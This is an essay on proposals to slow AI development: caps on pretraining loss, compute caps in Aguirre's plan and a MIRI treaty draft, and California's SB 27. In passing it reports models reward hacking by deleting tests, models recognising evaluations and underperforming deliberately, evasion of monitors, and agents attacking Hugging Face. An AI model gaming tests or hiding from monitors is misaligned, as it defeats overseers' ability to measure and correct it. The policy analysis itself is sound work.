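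The flat part of the curve, before 2026, may also understate progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI roughly doubled the vocabulary of its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, GPT-4o was a better predictor than its score suggests. The change can't explain the steep fall two years later.

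A commenter on LessWrong gives a more mundane account in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which Greg Brockman described as the combined result of two years of research. It may then have had spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, and the long-run average is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that scored 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is faster than the rate on METR's first line but only about a quarter of the rate on its second.

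Anthropic's curve gives a partial check, since OpenAI's backlog can't have affected it. It includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model's loss was sharply lower. This is mild evidence for a change that affects more than one company, although a single model can't establish a trend. To choose between the explanations, one would most need to know how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's scores plotted against training compute, which would show this.

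### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it doesn't change when developers improve the model afterwards through reinforcement learning. He demonstrates this with OpenAI's own figures, which Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report. Capability here is a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks when Todd described it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

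| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's test | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained its reasoning models, o1 and o3, with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that kind of training. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build o3, which scored 12 points higher.

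The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much each method contributed. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to less than one point, so reinforcement learning and other later improvements account for about 21 of the 22 points o3 gained over GPT-4o. Getting all 22 from pretraining would have required a loss of about 0.84. At the rate of progress before 2026, that would have taken nearly three years, but o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o.

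Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator can therefore be confident that a model with a very low loss is capable, but can't assume that one with a high loss isn't.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, during that same period. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that the company was making almost no progress while the field was speeding up.

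Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He used the pretraining loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, to predict their scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a limit, with a range from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, they would gain about 14 points in two years under a limit, instead of 27 without one.

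This probably overestimates what a limit could achieve, because the developers Ivanov studied were free to work on pretraining. Under a limit, they would move people and chips to other methods. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies.

None of this shows that pretraining is unimportant. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge that later training makes accessible, and GPT-4.5 would presumably have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning. Pachocki had also named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty and proposed using "other measurements". Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against limiting pretraining loss alone, which is a simpler policy than Pachocki suggested.

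### Comparing companies and catching cheats

Companies would also have to measure loss the same way. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, and that vocabularies also differ between companies. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

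Two models can predict a file equally well and still have different losses, because loss is averaged over tokens and the models may cut the file into different numbers of them. If the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 900 in both cases, a model that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, and one that cuts it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69. The second would be inside the range that worries Pachocki, and the first would look no better than GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference, because that number is the same for every model. OpenAI's staff said such an adjustment would not be hard, and Ivanov made one for his study.

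The test text is a second obstacle. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan says that people can compare the slopes of the two published curves but not their heights. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, suggests that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. The text would have to be newer than every model's training data, as Ivanov's was, or a model could score well because it had already trained on it. The third party would therefore have to replace the text regularly and keep its difficulty constant, so that a limit of 0.70 meant the same thing each year.

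Companies that want to stay under a limit have the opposite temptation, to make their models score badly. Kaplan thinks they could do this with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable AI that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

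A less obvious version would also work. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10^−30, each adds 69 to the total loss, and the average rises by about 0.07. That would disguise a model with a loss of 0.69 as one with a loss of 0.76.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases. Cases in which a company has an honest reason for a change are harder. For example, a developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once because this works better, and the model's ordinary loss might get worse as a side effect. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

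### Whether a limit could make AI more dangerous

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit could lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead of improving pretraining, perhaps using smaller pretrained models. The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks, so it can also reward cheating. For example, a model that passes a coding task by deleting the tests may learn that getting around restrictions is rewarded. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

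The strength of this argument depends on what companies would do without a limit. They already use reinforcement learning heavily because it works well, and a limit might increase that use only slightly. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage, and says there is not yet a reliable science of alignment. But his argument undermines the assumption that slowing one kind of progress must at least be harmless.

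Larsen and colleagues see the gap as a reason to add to the proposal, and they don't think it makes a limit harmful. They find it plausible that companies could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then probably build more intelligent successors without breaking the limit.

### Unused progress

A limit on loss would also leave companies free to keep looking for better pretraining methods, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists among the problems Anthropic raised. Unused discoveries would accumulate into what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Competitors who had never accepted the limit could get these discoveries through theft or leaks. A company that abandoned the limit, or waited until everyone lifted it, could also catch up very quickly.

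By METR's figures, if companies stopped at a loss of 0.76 for six months while research continued at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, they would have the methods to reach 0.68 by the end. Their next model could then cross the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in one step. People would have had six more months to prepare, but no chance to study a model partway through that range.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think companies should slow down now, because alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate. An overhang is harmful on balance only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good, and companies could avoid the rush by raising the limit gradually. They point out that other ways of slowing AI have the same problem. For instance, companies that moved chips from capability research to safety could move them back. But they consider the proposal worse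 than the alternatives, and would like it much better if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They also want an independent body to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't mention.

Stein-Perlman is more hostile. He thinks restricting which models companies may create is a bad way to slow AI, and that loss is a poor basis even for restrictions of that kind. He prefers caps on compute, or mandatory delays before companies use new models.

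### Kaplan's alternative

Mowshowitz complained on November 30 that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete measure. Four days later Kaplan named three things that he would track alongside loss:

- a model's overall capability after all its training, on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

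Anthropic already reports a version of the third. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Kaplan wants companies to share such data, and wants outside evaluators working inside them to check figures for models the public can't use.

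These measures reflect the danger more directly than loss does. A model that can hide its actions from its monitors is a threat regardless of its loss. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the third measure tracks such self-improvement directly. The measures would also have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5.

An index of benchmarks also has weaknesses. It depends on which tests its makers choose, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. Loss is less exposed to this problem, because a model that has only learned to predict text hasn't been trained in how to behave during an evaluation.

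Timing is a bigger difference. A developer can estimate a model's loss before training it, so it knows beforehand whether it is about to cross a limit. But it can't measure how well a model evades monitoring until the model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it.

To deal with this, Kaplan would combine his measures with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. During the wait, evaluators could test the model, and it would not speed up the development of its successor. But the company would still have built the model and would have to keep it secure and under control. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of the same concerns about self-improvement.

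## Caps on computation as a way to slow AI

SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026, includes both of Stein-Perlman's preferred ways of slowing AI: caps on compute and delays before companies use new models. Two earlier proposals would apply worldwide. Between them, the three proposals target the operations that go into one model, the speed at which it runs, the number of chips anyone may keep in one place, and the share of a company's computing that goes into research. The target determines what developers can still do and how they might get around the limit.

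### Why people who want a slowdown start with chips

Anyone who has a trained model can copy the file and send it abroad in minutes, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool every chip. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

A government that wants to count new AI chips can start at a handful of factories, because few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print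 the finest circuits.

Scher's team thinks size and electricity use would reveal any data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. The team is unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Chips could also enforce rules themselves. Many phones already block unapproved software, and Aguirre proposes building similar features into AI chips. A chip might need a new licence after a certain number of operations, or connect only to chips on an approved list. It could also show roughly where it is by answering a timed message, since no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent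 government, so they would rely on inspectors at first.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and some of its later rules covered dozens of countries. These controls are meant to keep America ahead, not to slow AI development everywhere. Anthropic argues for keeping that lead, and calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. But a country that can't buy chips has a reason to make its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. A worldwide cap would then depend on China letting inspectors into its factories, and it is less likely to admit them for a rival trying to stay ahead of it.

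### Aguirre's cap and his definition of AGI

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or to run one at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. He would cap speed because people can't supervise a system that thinks and acts far faster than they do. The speed cap is generous, since it allows about as much computation per second as 100,000 H100s perform or, on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, 100,000 human brains.

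His way of counting is unusually strict. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected it, such as producing its training data or training a larger model to teach it. A company therefore couldn't stay under the cap by shifting most of the computation to the larger model.

Aguirre uses compute to define what governments should prohibit, because a prohibition needs a clear boundary. The cap is meant to stop superintelligence. He doubts that it would stop AGI unless it were quite low, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. For AGI he adds a test based on three properties, whose initials match the abbreviation:

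- Autonomy: the system can carry out tasks of many steps without much human oversight.
- Generality: it can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A self-driving car has autonomy but not generality. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, and GPT-4 had only generality. Under his rules, a developer whose system is strong in two of these three properties would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. If the system is strong in all three, the developer would need a government's approval before training and would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had been careful, unless it could show beforehand that the system was safe.

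This mixture sensibly uses a number to decide what is prohibited and the vaguer test to decide duties and liability. But someone could still go to prison partly because of the vaguer test, as under Sanders and Casar's bill, because Aguirre wants executives to face criminal penalties in the worst cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. A regulator who approves models before training must also judge properties the models don't have yet. And the test may no longer distinguish between many frontier systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were general models with expert hacking skill that planned and acted over many steps without supervision.

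The number is also out of date. When Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no one had used that much computation to train a model. The largest models now take about that much, so the cap would no longer leave room for growth.

He would start with the United States asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Registration and controls on chips would follow within about a year, and then an agreement with China and other chip-making countries under an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The United States could lift its pause if the other countries refused to take similar steps.

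### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. They have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Like *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It has these limits:

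| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of older models, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft limits computation as a second-best to limiting what models can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but avoids having to apply that definition by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

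By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and people could keep using these. They set the limit below the frontier to leave room for better algorithms, and they point out that the naval treaty of 1922 also set limits low enough that countries had to scrap warships they already had.

Verification would work roughly as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and hands over a register of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
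2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
3. At each facility, inspectors watch how operators use the chips. They can measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result.
4. A developer who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP submits its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing.
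5. Countries also look for hidden projects through their intelligence services, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers.

The figure of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone who kept them at home could reach the monitored range but could not practically reach the prohibited one. Inspectors can also make use of the fact that chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running one. Slow cables between the chips would allow a company to serve customers but not to train models.

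The authors acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want the two countries to act together.

### California's cap on a share

Senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, jointly presented SB 27. The bill applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving companies. It sets no maximum size for a model, and it does not depend on China's participation or a register of the world's chips.

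*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of the bill, describes two limits that would start on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the percentage of its compute that a company could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The second would require the company to wait before using a new model to automate that research. During the wait, it could test, sell or further train the model, or use it for safety work, but further training would restart the waiting period. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

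Capping a share of computation suits a state law better than capping the total. A cap on total FLOP would go out of date as chips improve, and it would stop a company from buying chips to serve more customers, which the bill's supporters don't fear. A cap on the share targets the research itself, including small experiments that a limit on training runs would miss. It is also simple to adjust, and under SB 27 California's emergency services office could do so every quarter. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had recommended that governments measure what frontier models can do and change companies' required allocations accordingly.

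A cap slows AI research more if it covers the computation that runs AI agents as well as the computation used for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for research output, a company that loses half its experimental compute can partly make up for it with more thinking labour. But if AI supplies nearly all of that labour and the cap halves both the labour and the experimental compute, output halves too, however easily one can replace the other.

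But a cap on the share of a company's computation that goes to research still lets research grow as the company's total grows. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 80,000 for research. A cap of 40% cuts that to 40,000. If the company then doubles its chips, it can use 80,000 for research again, as long as it has other uses for the remaining 120,000. A company with many paying customers can find those uses much more easily than one with few. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that one OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, is worried about fractional caps but supports other parts of the bill.

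Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27 and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it. They think it could gain about a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. Their main worry is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company might do its research with smaller ones. They think a new model trained with less compute than that can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be available under a delay of several months. They also fear that the bill is too late, since Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, a month after the limits would start. Companies could choose how to measure their compute, and no independent body would have to check their figures until October 2028.

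The timetable is very fast for a law. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session starts in earnest on January 4, which leaves less than three months. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* also describes a draft federal law that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like California's a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly, but he no longer thinks people can wait.

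### How long a fixed cap lasts

Better algorithms loosen any fixed cap. Suppose governments set one at 10^25 FLOP to stop anyone from building a model that takes 10^26 today. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the model fits under the cap once efficiency has improved tenfold:

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

After about two years and one month, anyone could legally build the model that the cap was meant to prevent. Other rates of progress and a lower cap give these times:

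| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time gained by a cap of 10^25 | Time gained by a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

Aguirre cites the 2.5-fold figure, which comes from image recognition, and accepts that a cap on compute would not be useful for very long at that rate. He would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improved. He also argues that a few years of control are worth having even if control gets harder later.

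As the cap falls, the agency has to monitor more and more of the world's computers, which is the problem Mueller's argument raises. To keep up with threefold gains a year, it would have to lower the cap from 10^25 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over six years, and 16 H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in a week. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

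They would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well, the most controversial part of their agreement. The 1.3-fold row shows roughly what a fairly successful restriction might achieve. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. They think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors can interview them.

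That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. AI systems already do a substantial part of the research at leading companies, and nobody can count them the way one counts scientists. The authors had warned that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

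### Clusters that nobody is watching

McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic discoveries public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, inspectors would need to watch smaller clusters sooner.

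By the treaty's own figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, about the size at which Scher's team becomes unsure it could be found, would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same cluster could get the same result in a little over four months.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models, and the strongest may be exceptions. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this year's better methods would cut that to 10^26. If so, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is years away from a model of that level. Nesov is right that the required compute matters, because a treaty could keep a hidden project from reaching the frontier but not from building a model that would have been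 at the frontier two years earlier. Such a treaty is enough if the danger comes only from the strongest model, but not if an older one can already help someone make a biological weapon.

### Chips left over

A cap on training doesn't stop anyone from buying chips, and companies would still want chips to serve customers. Suppose a cap lasted two years, and each year the compute available for the largest training run grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold. When the cap ended, a developer could increase effective compute 225-fold in one step. If a ban on algorithm research had also worked perfectly, the increase would be 25-fold.

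The same chips would make it easy to break the agreement. One data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues recognise that destroying the chips and closing the factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI, and their proposal would let the United States and China limit how many new ones the world makes each year. They also suggest lifting the restrictions only once a monitored international project exists, so that ending the cap wouldn't start a race.

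SB 27 is more exposed to this problem because a company could move the chips it uses for customers back to research on the day the limit ended, without buying anything. The state could raise the percentage gradually, as Larsen and colleagues recommend for limits on loss, but not if a court strikes down the law or Congress overrides it.

### Who would control the computing

Mueller objects to compute regulation in general because it gives a great deal of power to whoever can switch off the world's AI chips. This objection has more force against a treaty that tracks every cluster worth $500,000 than against a law that requires reports from a few companies. Aguirre concedes that his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation within each country, but he thinks that is safer than letting governments take over the most powerful AI. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments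 could each veto changes to the rules, and other countries would have only the influence that those two allowed them.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The disagreement is about forecasts. This argument should persuade someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but anyone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would be accepting a system of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

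A cap also favours whoever was ahead when it began. The treaty would let companies keep running the models they already have, while newcomers couldn't train anything as large. SB 27 does the opposite, since it restricts only the biggest developers. But start-ups could use those developers' newest models for AI research without delay, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the companies the bill is meant to slow.

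### Whether limits on size favour dangerous designs

Some people think a cap would make AI more dangerous, as in the AI Alignment Forum essay *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*. One reason to think so is that developers who can't build larger models will try to get more out of small ones. A small, powerful model is easier to steal, hide and run on ordinary hardware, and inspectors who look for large data centres will miss it. Export controls provide some evidence for this. DeepSeek, which had less access to the best chips than its American rivals, produced a leading model with a third of the computation set by the EU's threshold, then gave the weights away. It might have done both without the controls, because efficiency saves money and free models attract users.

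Aguirre expects the opposite effect. He hopes that developers who can't train one enormous network will combine several smaller ones with ordinary software, and that these parts will exchange messages people can read. Such systems take more engineering, and he thinks a cap would make them worth the effort. This is possible, but a cap on compute wouldn't require the messages to be readable, and developers would choose whatever worked best for the same number of operations.

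Kaplan's objection to limits on loss, that they would push companies towards reinforcement learning, applies less to caps on compute. The treaty and Aguirre's plan both count reinforcement learning towards the total, so switching to it would not let a company use more compute. Companies would have a stronger incentive to use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies together. Aguirre's limit on speed is meant to prevent this, but 10^20 FLOP/s is too high to do much. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so a system could run seven million copies, each writing 100 tokens a second, without exceeding the limit.
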